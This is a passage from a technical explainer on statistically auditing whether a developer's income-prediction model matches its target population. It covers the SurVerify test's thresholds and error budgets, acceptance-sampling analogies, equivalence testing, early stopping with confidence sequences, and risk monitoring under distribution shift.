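5. Subtract the training loss from this average. Accept if the difference is at most $3\varepsilon$, and reject otherwise.

When a developer makes the claim, they have already done steps 2 and 3. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a reported training loss of 0.10, the income model passes if its average loss on the audit sample is at most 0.25.

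With $d$ for the functional distance between $f_S$ and $f^*$, the guarantee reads

$$d^2\le\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\;\Pr[\text{accept}]\ge1-\delta,\qquad d^2>5\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\;\Pr[\text{reject}]\ge1-\delta .$$

It holds if both samples are large enough, the two noise floors are equal, and the excess loss equals the squared distance. The record counts below use the corrected, one-directional form of Hoeffding's inequality, which gives 3,015 records for $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$. Basu and colleagues suggest a $\delta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, and lowering it to 0.01 raises the count to 5,056.

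The chance that an accepted model is good depends on what developers submit, as well as on how often the test errs on good and bad models. Suppose that of every 100 submitted models, 90 lie beyond the rejection limit and 10 lie within the tolerance, and that the test errs on one in ten of each. It then accepts 9 bad models and 9 good ones.

### Where the threshold comes from

Since the expected loss on the claimed distribution is $d^2$ plus the noise floor, a training loss within $0.1\varepsilon$ of that floor gives

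$$d^2-0.1\varepsilon\;\le\;L^*(f_S)-\hat L_S(f_S)\;\le\;d^2+0.1\varepsilon .$$

A model within the tolerance therefore has an expected gap of at most $1.1\varepsilon$, and a model beyond the rejection limit has one above $4.9\varepsilon$. Setting the threshold at the midpoint, $3\varepsilon$, leaves a margin of $1.9\varepsilon$ on each side for sampling error. As long as the audit average stays within $1.9\varepsilon$ of its expectation, the test classifies both kinds of model correctly. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, the bounds on the expected gaps are 0.055 and 0.245, the threshold is 0.15 and the margin is 0.095.

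The training loss need not be accurate to $0.1\varepsilon$. If the auditor accepted $0.5\varepsilon$ instead, the expected gaps would be $1.5\varepsilon$ and $4.5\varepsilon$, so the threshold would stay at $3\varepsilon$ and the margin would shrink to $1.5\varepsilon$. The audit sample would have to grow by 60%, to about 4,840 records, but the minimum training sample would shrink by a factor of 25, because its size grows with the inverse square of the accuracy. This change is worthwhile when the developer has few records and the auditor can easily get more.

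The same margin must also cover error from flaws in the audit sample. Some workers refuse to be interviewed, so the auditor draws from a distribution $D'$ that is only close to $D^*$. Basu and colleagues note that adjusting the tolerance and the error budget can account for this, but they don't calculate the size of the adjustment. If the total variation distance between $D'$ and $D^*$ is $\eta$, the expected value of a loss between 0 and 4 differs between them by at most $4\eta$, and the margin falls to $1.9\varepsilon-4\eta$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, a distance of 0.0025 raises the required audit sample by a quarter, to about 3,770 records. At a distance of about 0.024, the margin is zero and no sample size can restore the guarantee.

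### Three shares of the budget

SurVerify can go wrong at three points, and Basu and colleagues allow each a probability of $\delta/3$.

| Step | What can go wrong | Share | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | It differs from the noise floor by more than $0.1\varepsilon$ | $\delta/3$ | Either error |
| Early exits | The running total for a good model looks too high | $\delta/3$ | False rejection |
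| Final check | The audit average strays by more than $1.9\varepsilon$ | $\delta/3$ | Either error |

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent. This limits the chance of a false rejection to $\delta$. The limit for a false acceptance is $2\delta/3$, because an early exit can only reject, which leaves the training loss and the final check as the only sources of error when the model is bad. With $\delta=0.1$, a model within the tolerance fails with probability at most 1/10, and a model beyond the rejection limit passes with probability at most 1/15.

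The proof doesn't quite stay within these shares. The published minimum training sample size includes a term proportional to $\ln(4/\delta)$, which keeps the chance of a misleading training loss below $\delta$ instead of $\delta/3$. Replacing $\ln(4/\delta)$ with $\ln(12/\delta)$ corrects this and makes the term about 30% larger when $\delta=0.1$.

The shares needn't be equal either. An auditor who has already collected all the records gains nothing from exiting early and can give the early exit's third of the error budget to the final check. The audit sample then falls from 3,015 to 2,401 records. The bound on false acceptance rises from $2\delta/3$ to $\delta$, which is still within the guarantee.

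The error budget covers one audit. If a developer whose model lies beyond the rejection limit can request a new sample after each failure, and each attempt has a one-in-fifteen chance of passing, the model has about a 50% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A regulator who allows repeat audits of an unchanged model therefore has to divide the error budget among them.

### The price of a narrow indifference zone

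Between $\varepsilon$ and $5\varepsilon$, the guarantee permits either verdict, which may worry a buyer. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the auditor intends to accept typical prediction differences of up to 0.22 but may accept differences of up to 0.5. One remedy is to lower the rejection limit.

If the auditor puts the limit at $r\varepsilon$ instead of $5\varepsilon$, the smallest expected gap for a bad model becomes $(r-0.1)\varepsilon$. The midpoint and the margin are then

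$$\text{threshold}=\frac{r+1}{2}\,\varepsilon,\qquad \text{margin}=\frac{r-1.2}{2}\,\varepsilon .$$

With a limit of $2\varepsilon$, the margin is only $0.4\varepsilon$. The number of records needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so it is $(1.9/0.4)^2$, or about 23, times the number needed for a margin of $1.9\varepsilon$.

| Rejection limit | Threshold | Margin | Audit records for $\varepsilon=0.05$, $\delta=0.1$ |
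|---|---|---|---|
| $10\varepsilon$ | $5.5\varepsilon$ | $4.4\varepsilon$ | 563 |
| $5\varepsilon$ | $3\varepsilon$ | $1.9\varepsilon$ | 3,015 |
| $3\varepsilon$ | $2\varepsilon$ | $0.9\varepsilon$ | 13,437 |
| $2\varepsilon$ | $1.5\varepsilon$ | $0.4\varepsilon$ | 68,024 |
| $1.5\varepsilon$ | $1.25\varepsilon$ | $0.15\varepsilon$ | about 484,000 |

At $1.2\varepsilon$ the margin reaches zero, because the uncertainty in the training loss takes up the whole zone. If the training loss were within $0.01\varepsilon$ of the noise floor, the test with a limit of $2\varepsilon$ would need about 45,000 audit records instead of 68,024. But the developer would need a hundred times as many training records, so this is rarely a sensible way to shrink the audit.

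### When one error is worse than the other

A threshold in the middle makes sense if the auditor wants to guard equally against both errors, but often one is much worse. A wrongly rejected developer can collect more evidence and apply again, while a wrongly accepted model may set people's pay or benefits for years.

Let $\alpha$ be the probability of false rejection that the auditor allows in the final check, and $\beta$ the probability of false acceptance. Suppose for the moment that the training loss is certain to lie within $0.1\varepsilon$ of the noise floor. The threshold $c$ then divides a distance of $3.8\varepsilon$, from $1.1\varepsilon$ to $4.9\varepsilon$, into one margin for each error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the number of records must be at least

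$$\frac{8\ln(1/\alpha)}{(c-1.1\varepsilon)^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{8\ln(1/\beta)}{(4.9\varepsilon-c)^2}.$$

Moving $c$ reduces one requirement and increases the other, so the best threshold makes them equal. It is

$$c=1.1\varepsilon+3.8\varepsilon\cdot\frac{\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)}}{\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}} .$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.001$, the logarithms are 2.30 and 6.91, and the threshold moves from $3\varepsilon$ to about $2.5\varepsilon$. At a tolerance of 0.05, the audit then needs 3,809 records. Keeping the threshold at $3\varepsilon$ would raise this to 6,124, because the margin against false acceptance would be smaller and more records would be needed to meet the strict limit $\beta$. The threshold moves only slightly, even though $\alpha$ is a hundred times $\beta$, because it depends on them only through the square roots of their logarithms.

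In practice, a misleading training loss can also cause a false acceptance. If that happens with a probability of one in thirty, as in the equal split for $\delta=0.1$, no audit sample can guarantee a false acceptance rate of one in a thousand. The auditor has to require a larger training sample, so that the risk of a misleading loss fits within the 0.001. Allotting half of the 0.001 to that risk raises the audit sample to about 4,050 records and leaves the threshold near $2.5\varepsilon$.

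### The acceptance curve

A fuller description of a test gives the probability of acceptance at every distance. For SurVerify, this probability is near 1 for a perfect model and at least $1-\delta$ up to a squared distance of $\varepsilon$. It then falls through the indifference zone and is below $\delta$ beyond $5\varepsilon$. It is about one half at $3\varepsilon$, where the expected gap equals the threshold. More records make the drop steeper but do not move its centre.

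Basu and colleagues measured how often the test accepts models at different distances, using ridge regression on synthetic data with 50 inputs, 100,000 training records, 818 audit records and a tolerance of 0.05. They ran the test 50 times at each distance. It accepted every model up to a squared distance of 0.09, then 96% at 0.11, 74% at 0.14, 6% at 0.18 and none from 0.21. (They label these distances FDD, but the values are evidently squared, since acceptance passes one half near $3\varepsilon=0.15$.) The outcome was uncertain only between about 0.10 and 0.20, a range half as wide as the one the guarantee does not cover, from 0.05 to 0.25, because Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for losses that vary far more than these did.

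Factories have long used curves of this kind. A buyer who receives a large lot of parts inspects a few and accepts or rejects the whole lot. *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, from a handbook by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the acceptable quality level as a share of defective parts that the buyer should usually accept, and the lot tolerance percent defective as a share that the buyer should usually reject. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a lot at the acceptable quality level, and the consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a lot at the lot tolerance percent defective.

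In an audit, $\varepsilon$ serves as the acceptable level and $5\varepsilon$ as the intolerable level. The developer bears the risk of false rejection, and the buyer or the public bears the risk of false acceptance. Industry typically sets both risks between 0.01 and 0.2, so a false acceptance rate of 0.001 would be unusually strict.

NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* gives the example of a plan that inspects 52 parts and rejects the lot if more than 3 are defective. ("OC" stands for operating characteristic, the industrial name for the acceptance curve.) The plan accepts 99.8% of lots with 1% defective parts, 93% of those with 3%, 50% of those with 7% and 11.5% of those with 12%. If the buyer sets the two levels at 3% and 12%, the producer's risk is 7% and the consumer's risk is 11.5%. These levels differ by a factor of four, close to SurVerify's five. To design a plan,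 the buyer fixes two levels and two risks and solves for the sample size and the permitted number of defects, much as the auditor solved for $n$ and $c$ above. But the buyer can calculate the curve exactly, because defects in a random sample from a large lot follow a known distribution, while the auditor doesn't know the distribution of squared errors and has to rely on bounds.

Auditors can easily overlook the gap between the two levels and ask only for "95% confidence". *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk*, a guide to acceptance testing, warns that ignoring this gap gives a flawed perception of risk. Two audits with the same $\delta$ can differ greatly in what they let through, as the limits of $10\varepsilon$ and $1.5\varepsilon$ in the table above show.

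Industrial inspection also offers a way to judge an audit regime as a whole. If the buyer inspects every part in a rejected lot and replaces the defective ones, the parts that reach customers are better on average than those that arrive. With the plan for 52 parts, the average share of defects after this screening is highest, at 3.7%, when 6% of incoming parts are defective. Better lots contain fewer defects to begin with, and the buyer rejects most of the worse lots. The same calculation applies to the synthetic experiment if every developer submits a model at the same distance and replaces a rejected model with a perfect one. Multiplying each squared distance by its acceptance rate gives a maximum of about 0.106, at a squared distance of 0.11. The average squared distance of the models in use would then be at most about twice the tolerance, although the guarantee for any single model is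 weaker.

### Who bears the burden of proof

With a full-sized sample, SurVerify controls both errors, so the presumption matters mainly when the auditor has too few records to control both.

Methods for monitoring deployed models start from the assumption that the model is sound. The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas raises an alarm only when a lower bound on the new loss exceeds an upper bound on the original loss plus the tolerance. They typically give each bound half of the permitted false alarm rate. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, keep the same rule but tighten the bounds by adding unlabelled records, for which another model supplies the missing outcomes. A small labelled sample corrects the bias this introduces. Both methods limit false alarms but do not guarantee that a harmful change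 will be detected within a given number of records.

Equivalence testing presumes the opposite. Dette, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2018), in *Equivalence of regression curves*, start from the hypothesis that two regression curves differ by at least a chosen limit, and declare them equivalent only if the data refute it. One of their distances is the squared difference between the curves, integrated over the range of inputs. Unlike the functional distance, it doesn't weight inputs by how common they are. With $\hat d_2$ for its estimate from $n$ records in total, $\hat\sigma/\sqrt n$ for the standard error and $\varepsilon$ for the limit, they declare equivalence at the 5% level if

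$$\hat d_2<\varepsilon-1.645\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

To declare equivalence, the estimated distance between the curves must be below the limit by a margin that is larger when the estimate is less precise. As the samples grow, the probability of declaring equivalence tends to 1 for curves closer than the limit, to 0 for curves further apart, and to 5% for curves exactly at the limit.

Drug regulators use this approach to decide whether a generic medicine can replace a branded one. Dette and colleagues also describe bridging studies, in which a regulator asks whether results about a drug's dose and effect from one region apply to the population of another, a question close to the auditor's.

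Suppose the auditor of the income model has only 1,000 records, with $\varepsilon=0.05$, and observes a gap of 0.15 between the audit loss and the training loss. By Hoeffding's inequality, at the error rate of one in thirty used for the final check, the sample average can differ from its expected value by up to 0.165.

- An auditor who presumes that the model is sound rejects only if the gap exceeds $0.055+0.165=0.22$. The model passes.
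- An auditor who presumes that the squared distance is above $5\varepsilon$ accepts only if the gap is below $0.245-0.165=0.08$. The model fails.

The two auditors disagree about every gap between 0.08 and 0.22. Their cut-offs move closer as the sample grows and meet at 0.15, SurVerify's threshold, when it reaches 3,015 records. They meet only because the auditors' presumptions use different limits. If the second auditor used $\varepsilon$ as the limit for equivalence, the cut-off would be $0.045-0.165=-0.12$, and it would stay below the first auditor's however many records they drew.

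The best argument for presuming that the model is sound is the expense of responding to alarms. Zhang and colleagues point out that an alarm may lead the operator to retrain or replace the model, and Podkopaev and Ramdas add that many changes in the data do no harm. In monitoring, evidence also supports the presumption, because the model has already performed well on labelled data from its original setting, but there is no such evidence for a developer's untested claim.

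The case for presuming a mismatch rests largely on incentives. *Logistic Regression Equivalence* (Ashiri-Prossner and Benjamini, 2022) studies automated exams that diagnose learning disabilities in Israeli higher education, where the organisation running the exams must decide whether men and women need separate models. Finding a difference costs the organisation money, and if the test presumes no difference, a small sample or imprecise measurement makes that finding less likely. An equivalence test presumes a difference, which gives the organisation a reason to collect larger samples and measure more precisely.

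They illustrate this with the means of two groups whose values have a variance of 1. The following table applies their formulas at the 5% level, with 0.5 as the largest acceptable difference.

| Records per group | Conclude "different" if the observed difference is above | Conclude "equivalent" if it is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.43 |

With an observed difference of 0.2 and 10 records per group, a test for difference and a test for equivalence are both inconclusive, so the outcome goes to whichever side the presumption favors. With 1,000 records per group, the first test shows that the groups differ, and the second shows that the difference is small enough to ignore. More data makes the equivalence test easier for an honest developer to pass, which gives the developer a reason to pay for a larger audit.

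For a developer's claim, presuming a mismatch therefore seems the better default when records are few.

An equivalence test is useful only if a sample can confirm the claim. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2025) proved that some claims cannot be confirmed from any sample. The paper considers using a randomised experiment to check an observational study's estimates of how a treatment affects different kinds of people. The claim is that the bias in these estimates lies within chosen bounds for almost every combination of characteristics. If a test's null hypothesis is that this claim is false, and the test wrongly validates a study at most 5% of the time, it also validates an unbiased study at most 5% of the time, however large the experiment.

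The result assumes that the characteristics vary continuously, that the probability of treatment is fixed for people with given characteristics, and that nothing limits how abruptly the bias can change. Under these assumptions, the bias could fall outside the bounds in a group so small that the experiment would probably miss it. A test that treats the claim as true by default can still detect some biases. Fawkes and colleagues also show that validation becomes possible if the bias varies smoothly.

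This result does not apply to SurVerify because the functional distance is an average. A large disagreement about a tiny group of workers barely changes that average if predictions are bounded. An auditor who wanted to certify that the model accurately predicts mean income for almost every kind of worker would face the same obstacle, unless they could assume that mean income varies smoothly with the inputs.

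## Stopping the audit early

A model trained on the wrong population may show a large gap within the first hundred records, and an auditor who pays for every interview will want to stop there. But the thresholds derived so far hold only for a sample size chosen in advance. An auditor who checks the average after every record, and stops as soon as it crosses the threshold, is more likely to fail an honest developer by chance.

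### Why repeated looks inflate false rejections

Suppose that each worker's record is equally likely to count for or against a model that lies exactly at the tolerance. One test rejects the model after five records if all five count against it, which has a probability of 1/32, or 3.1%. Another test rejects after eight records if at least seven count against it, which has a probability of 9/256, or 3.5%. An auditor might apply both tests and reject if either does. A sample that fails the first test has an even chance of failing the second, because at least two of the next three records must also count against the model. The probability of a false rejection is therefore

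$$\frac{8}{256}+\frac{9}{256}-\frac{4}{256}=\frac{13}{256},$$

or 5.1%, although neither test alone exceeds 3.6%.

Each extra look adds less to the chance of a false rejection than the one before, because it reuses the earlier records, but the chance keeps growing. *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter, reports calculations from 1969 for an ordinary test with a 5% error rate and equally spaced looks. The chance of at least one false rejection is 14.2% after 5 looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that it reaches 100% if the sample can grow without limit. This is because once the sample is a hundred times larger, the old records make up only 1% of it, so the next look is almost a fresh test with its own 5% chance of a false rejection.

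### SurVerify's early exit

Basu and colleagues split the early exits' share of the error budget, $\delta/3$, equally among the $\tau$ possible looks, one for each audit record. The probability of a false rejection is therefore at most $\delta/(3\tau)$ at each look and, by the union bound, at most $\delta/3$ across all of them.

Let $G_t$ be the running gap, which is the sum of the first $t$ audit losses minus $t$ times the training loss. The auditor rejects as soon as

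$$G_t>1.1\,\varepsilon t+\sqrt{2t\ln\frac{3\tau}{\delta}} .$$

The first term is the largest running gap to expect from a model within the tolerance, including the permitted error in the training loss. The second is Hoeffding's margin for $t$ records at the reduced failure probability. (The printed algorithm raises its counter only after the check. Its first check therefore uses $t=0$ and would reject any model whose first loss is above zero. An auditor who implements it has to raise the counter first.)

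Dividing by $t$ turns this into a limit on the average gap. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, $\delta=0.1$ and $\tau=818$, as in the synthetic experiments, the limit is 0.50 after 100 records, 0.28 after 400 and 0.21 after 818. The final check rejects any gap above 0.15, so a model with a gap of 0.18 will usually stay under the limit for the whole sample and then fail the final check.

The boundary also shows roughly how long a bad model lasts. If the expected gap per record is $\Delta$, the running gap averages $t\Delta$. Setting this equal to the boundary and dividing by $\sqrt t$ gives $\sqrt t\,(\Delta-1.1\varepsilon)=\sqrt{2\ln(3\tau/\delta)}$, and therefore

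$$t\approx\frac{2\ln(3\tau/\delta)}{(\Delta-1.1\,\varepsilon)^2}.$$

With the same settings, the numerator is 20.2. The test rejects after about 366 records when the gap is 0.29 and after about 22 when it is 1.02. These figures are close to the averages of 390 and 27 that Basu and colleagues measured.

With the range correction, the margin doubles and $\tau$ rises to 3,015, so the two stopping times become about 1,653 and 98 records.

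Much of this delay comes from looking so often. The union bound divides the allowed failure probability among 3,015 looks, although the looks after 1,000 and 1,001 records use nearly the same data. If the auditor looks only after 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 records, each look can have a failure probability of $\delta/18$, and the logarithm falls from 11.4 to 5.2. An expected gap of 0.29 then passes the new boundary by the look at 800 records, and an expected gap of 1.02 passes it by the look at 50, so the auditor can reject sooner in both cases.

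Even with few looks, the union bound is stricter than necessary. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes a table that McPherson published for doctors running clinical trials. Testing at the 5% level on each of ten looks raises the overall false positive rate to nearly 20%, and testing at 1.07% per look brings it back to 5%. The union bound would allow only 0.5% per look. McPherson could allow more by calculating how strongly successive looks overlap, but an auditor can do the same only if they know the distribution of the averages.

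### Why SurVerify never accepts early

An audit can stop early if it crosses SurVerify's boundary, which is strong evidence that the squared distance exceeds $\varepsilon$. Even a very bad model stays below the boundary for the first few records, so staying below it is only weak evidence that the distance is within $\varepsilon$. An honest developer's audit therefore always uses the full sample.

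To accept early, the auditor would need evidence that the squared distance is not above $5\varepsilon$. Beyond that limit the expected gap is more than $4.9\varepsilon$, so a suitable rule accepts as soon as

$$G_t<4.9\,\varepsilon t-\sqrt{8t\ln\frac{3\tau}{\delta}} .$$

This rule is not part of SurVerify, but it fits within SurVerify's error budget. SurVerify uses only $2\delta/3$ of the allowed false-acceptance probability $\delta$, which leaves $\delta/(3\tau)$ for each of $\tau$ checks. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, a model with no gap would typically pass after about 1,520 records instead of 3,015. A model at the tolerance, with an expected gap of 0.055, would need about 2,530.

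An auditor can also stop, without adding any error, when the remaining records can no longer change the verdict. This is called curtailment in clinical trials. Suppose the training loss is 0.10. The auditor accepts at the final check if the 3,015 losses sum to at most $3{,}015\times0.25$, or about 754. Losses are never negative, so once the total passes 754 the model is certain to fail. A model with an average loss of 0.30 reaches that point after about 2,510 records, although its gap of 0.20 is too small for the early exit to catch. Curtailment saves few records when the developer is honest. If the average loss is 0.10, the auditor needs about 2,900 records before the model is certain to pass even if every remaining loss is the maximum.

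### Bounds that hold at every sample size

An ordinary confidence interval is reliable only at one sample size that the auditor fixed beforehand. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $C_1,C_2,\dots$, one after each record, that are all correct at once with high probability:

$$\Pr\big[\mu\in C_t\ \text{for every } t\ge1\big]\ge1-\alpha .$$

An auditor with a confidence sequence can check the result after every record, stop for any reason, or collect more records after a close result. SurVerify doesn't allow collecting extra records, because its error budget covers only $\tau$ records.

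The betting sets described earlier already have this property. If the game is fair, a gambler who plans to stop on reaching $1/\alpha$ still has an expected wealth of one unit, so the probability of ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. This result, Ville's inequality, covers all sample sizes at once with the same threshold and bound as for a single sample size.

The same argument turns Hoeffding's bound into a confidence sequence. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a version that gives each record a weight. With a constant weight $\lambda$ and losses of range $R$, it guarantees with probability at least $1-\alpha$ that, for every $t$,

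$$\sum_{i=1}^t(Z_i-\mu)\le\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda R^2}{8}\,t .$$

The right-hand side is a straight line in $t$ and doesn't depend on $\tau$. The auditor can use it in place of SurVerify's square-root margin, with $\alpha=\delta/3$ and $\lambda\approx0.059$, the value that detects a gap of 0.29 fastest. The line is then lower than the corrected SurVerify margin from the 44th record to the last. The table compares the approximate number of records before rejection for $R=4$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$.

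| Rule for early rejection | Gap of 0.29 | Gap of 1.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Union bound, a look after every record | 1,653 | 98 |
| Union bound, six looks | 800 | 50 |
| Straight-line confidence sequence, a look after every record | 493 | 68 |

With a constant weight, the margin per record never falls below $\lambda R^2/8$, here about 0.12, so the auditor can't expect to detect gaps below about 0.17, however many records they draw. Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid this by letting the weights shrink as the sample grows.

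The union bound also works without a maximum sample size if later looks receive smaller and smaller shares of the budget. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested two ways of dividing it on simulated outcomes of 0 or 1, with a look after every 25 records. When they halved the share at each look, the margin stopped shrinking, because the penalty for the smaller share grew as fast as the sample. Shares proportional to $1/i^2$ at the $i$-th look did better, but the betting bound was tighter than both at every sample size.

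Confidence sequences controlled the false positive rate in simulated experiments with no real effect. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) compared two options with identical success rates 10,000 times. Under continuous monitoring, the false positive rate approached 100% for an ordinary test but stayed below 5% for confidence sequences. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated 1,000 survey experiments, checking the results after every ten respondents from 100 up to 2,500. Ordinary tests again produced far too many false positives, while the rate for anytime-valid tests stayed below 5%.

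### What Wald's test assumes

The classical way to stop early is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. The test compares two fully specified distributions, $p_0$ and $p_1$. After each record with value $z$, the tester multiplies a running product by $p_1(z)/p_0(z)$. The tester stops and rejects $p_0$ if the product rises above an upper limit, or stops and accepts $p_0$ if it falls below a lower limit.

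If the auditor knew that prediction errors were normally distributed around zero, and the training loss were 0.10, the test would compare a mean squared error of 0.155, the highest expected from a model within the tolerance, with one of 0.345, the lowest expected from a model beyond the rejection limit. With a 1/30 chance of wrongly rejecting the first model and the same chance of wrongly accepting the second, Wald's approximations give an average of about 25 records to accept a model at 0.155 and 15 to reject one at 0.345.

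SurVerify needs thousands of records because it doesn't assume the distribution is known. Wald's test does, and it loses its guarantee if a few workers have far larger errors than the normal curve allows. Podkopaev and Ramdas reject it for monitoring deployed models because even its extensions to ranges of hypotheses require known distributions. Betting works the same way as Wald's test but doesn't require a known distribution. The gambler's multiplier $1+\lambda(Z-m)$ replaces the probability ratio, and both average 1 when the hypothesis being tested is true.

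### Testing whether risk has risen

Podkopaev and Ramdas use a confidence sequence in their monitoring test, described earlier. Their term for expected loss is risk. Let $R_S$ be the risk on the source, where the developer's data came from, and $R_T$ the risk on the target, where the new records come from. With $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{tol}}$ for the largest acceptable rise, the hypotheses are

$$H_0:\ R_T\le R_S+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{tol}}\qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\ R_T>R_S+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{tol}} .$$

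The test has three steps:

1. From a held-out source sample of fixed size, compute an upper bound $U_S$ that lies below $R_S$ with probability at most $\delta_S$.
2. After each new target record, compute a lower bound $L_t$ from a confidence sequence. The probability that it ever exceeds $R_T$ is at most $\delta_T$.
3. Raise an alarm as soon as $L_t>U_S+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{tol}}$.

If $H_0$ is true, a false alarm can happen only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong, so its probability is at most $\delta_S+\delta_T=\delta$ however long the monitor runs. Only the target needs a confidence sequence, because the tester computes the source bound once. For step 1, an auditor of the income model would need the developer's losses on held-out workers, since training losses are usually too low.

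In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas used a classifier to separate two overlapping groups of simulated points. The first group made up 25% of the source data, and the tolerance was a rise of five percentage points in the error rate. The classifier made more mistakes on the first group, so its error rate rose with that group's share. From the simulation's formulas, the error rate is 12.7% on the source data, and the rise exceeds the tolerance once the share passes 44%. They tried 20 shares between 10% and 90%, drew up to 2,000 target records in batches of 50, and repeated each run 250 times. The test that used betting bounds was the most powerful.

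With a source sample of 1,000 records, the upper bound was about 2.5 points above the estimated source risk. An alarm therefore usually required a target error rate above roughly 20%, which corresponds to a share of about 53%. For shares between 44% and 53%, the harm is real, but the tester would rarely detect it by collecting more target records and would need a larger source sample.

The test also works if the target population changes while the records arrive. It then tracks the running risk, the average expected loss over all target records so far. In another simulation, the first group's share began at 25% and rose by ten percentage points after every 200 records, up to 85%. The test consistently detected the harm, but a running average reacts slowly. The current error rate exceeded the tolerance after 400 records, and the running rate only after about 950. *On Continuous Monitoring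 of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses betting to monitor the current risk instead. The running and current risks are the same in an audit of one fixed population.

### Adding model-generated labels

Every record in these tests needs a true outcome, which is often the expensive part. Write $g$ for the helper model that guesses the missing outcomes in the method of Zhang and colleagues. For squared error, their estimate of the risk from one batch is

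$$\hat R=\underbrace{\eta\cdot\operatorname*{avg}_{\text{unlabelled}}\big(f(x)-g(x)\big)^2}_{\text{loss on guessed outcomes}}+\underbrace{\operatorname*{avg}_{\text{labelled}}\Big[\big(f(x)-y\big)^2-\eta\,\big(f(x)-g(x)\big)^2\Big]}_{\text{correction from true outcomes}} .$$

The number $\eta$ sets how much the estimate relies on the helper. Suppose $\eta=1$ and the income model's average loss on guessed incomes is 0.20 among unlabelled workers. Among labelled workers, its average loss is 0.22 on guessed incomes and 0.30 on true incomes. The estimate is then $0.20+0.30-0.22=0.28$.

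Both kinds of record come from the same population, so the two terms containing $g$ cancel on average and leave the true risk. This holds even if the guesses are uninformative, as long as the tester chooses $\eta$ from earlier batches only. Zhang and colleagues can therefore use the estimates in a confidence sequence and keep the false alarm guarantee of $\delta_S+\delta_T$ without assuming anything about the helper.

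Good guesses make the estimate less variable, because the loss on guessed outcomes rises and falls with the true loss, and subtracting it removes much of the shared variation. But the subtraction also widens the estimate's range. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the estimate can lie anywhere between $-\eta$ and $1+\eta$, which is three times the original range when $\eta=1$. A bound that uses only the range, such as Hoeffding's, would then require nine times as many batches. The method helps only with bounds that adapt to the variance, and only if the variance falls enough to offset the wider range.

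The experiments used one labelled and 15 unlabelled records per step and allowed a false alarm rate of 25%. In an image classification task with gradually increasing noise, the true risk crossed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only test at about step 800. A method from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) that uses no labels on the new data raised no alarm during the experiment. In a question-answering task for a language model, the risk crossed the limit at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500 and the labels-only test at about step 530.

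The method thus needed 30 to 40 fewer true labels out of several hundred, but it used more than 7,000 unlabelled records in each task. The alarm also came sooner with a better helper. In the question-answering task, when the method adjusted $\eta$ as it went, the average alarm came at step 509 with the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the helper and at step 450 with GPT-4.1.

Zhang and colleagues also got an earlier alarm, at step 760 instead of 790, when they used the image classifier as its own helper. This worked because the classifier gives a probability for each label, so its guessed label still produces a loss. An income model that gives a single number would match its own guess exactly, so every term with $g$ would be zero and the estimate would reduce to the labels-only average. An auditor of such a model therefore needs a separate helper.

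## How many samples each side needs

The size of SurVerify's audit sample doesn't depend on the number of input variables, $d$. Basu and colleagues present this as the method's main advantage over refitting the model, which takes more records as $d$ grows. However, the number of records the developer needs does depend on $d$. For a model with only ten inputs, refitting can also need fewer audit records than SurVerify.

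### The auditor's sample and the developer's sample

The auditor needs on the order of $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ records, regardless of $d$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, the published formula gives 754 records, and using the corrected range gives about four times as many.

The training sample has a harder job. The training loss has to be within $0.1\varepsilon$ of the noise floor, and Hoeffding's inequality can't guarantee this, because the developer chose $f_S$ using the same records. Basu and colleagues therefore use a bound that holds for every model in the class at once. For ridge regression, their appendix gives a sufficient training sample of

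$$m\ge\max\left\{\frac{51{,}200\,d}{\varepsilon^2},\ \frac{28{,}800\,\ln(4/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}.$$

For lasso, $\ln(2d)$ replaces $d$ in the first term. For kernel regression, the first term is $25{,}600\,r^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $r$ is the maximum length of a record's transformed inputs.

With ten variables and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the ridge formula requires 204.8 million training records, more than 120 times the number in the 2018 census income dataset. The table uses the published constants with $\delta=0.1$.

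| Variables | Training records, ridge | Training records, lasso | Training records, kernel with $r=1$ | Audit records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 205 million | 61 million | 42 million | 754 |
| 100 | 2.0 billion | 108 million | 42 million | 754 |
| 1,000 | 20 billion | 156 million | 42 million | 754 |

The kernel column is constant because the formula's second term, which doesn't contain $d$, is larger there. The widely used Gaussian kernel has $r=1$ no matter how many inputs it compares.

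### Where the training figures come from

These requirements rest on the Rademacher complexity, described earlier for yes/no rules. For regression models and a fixed sample of $m$ records, it is

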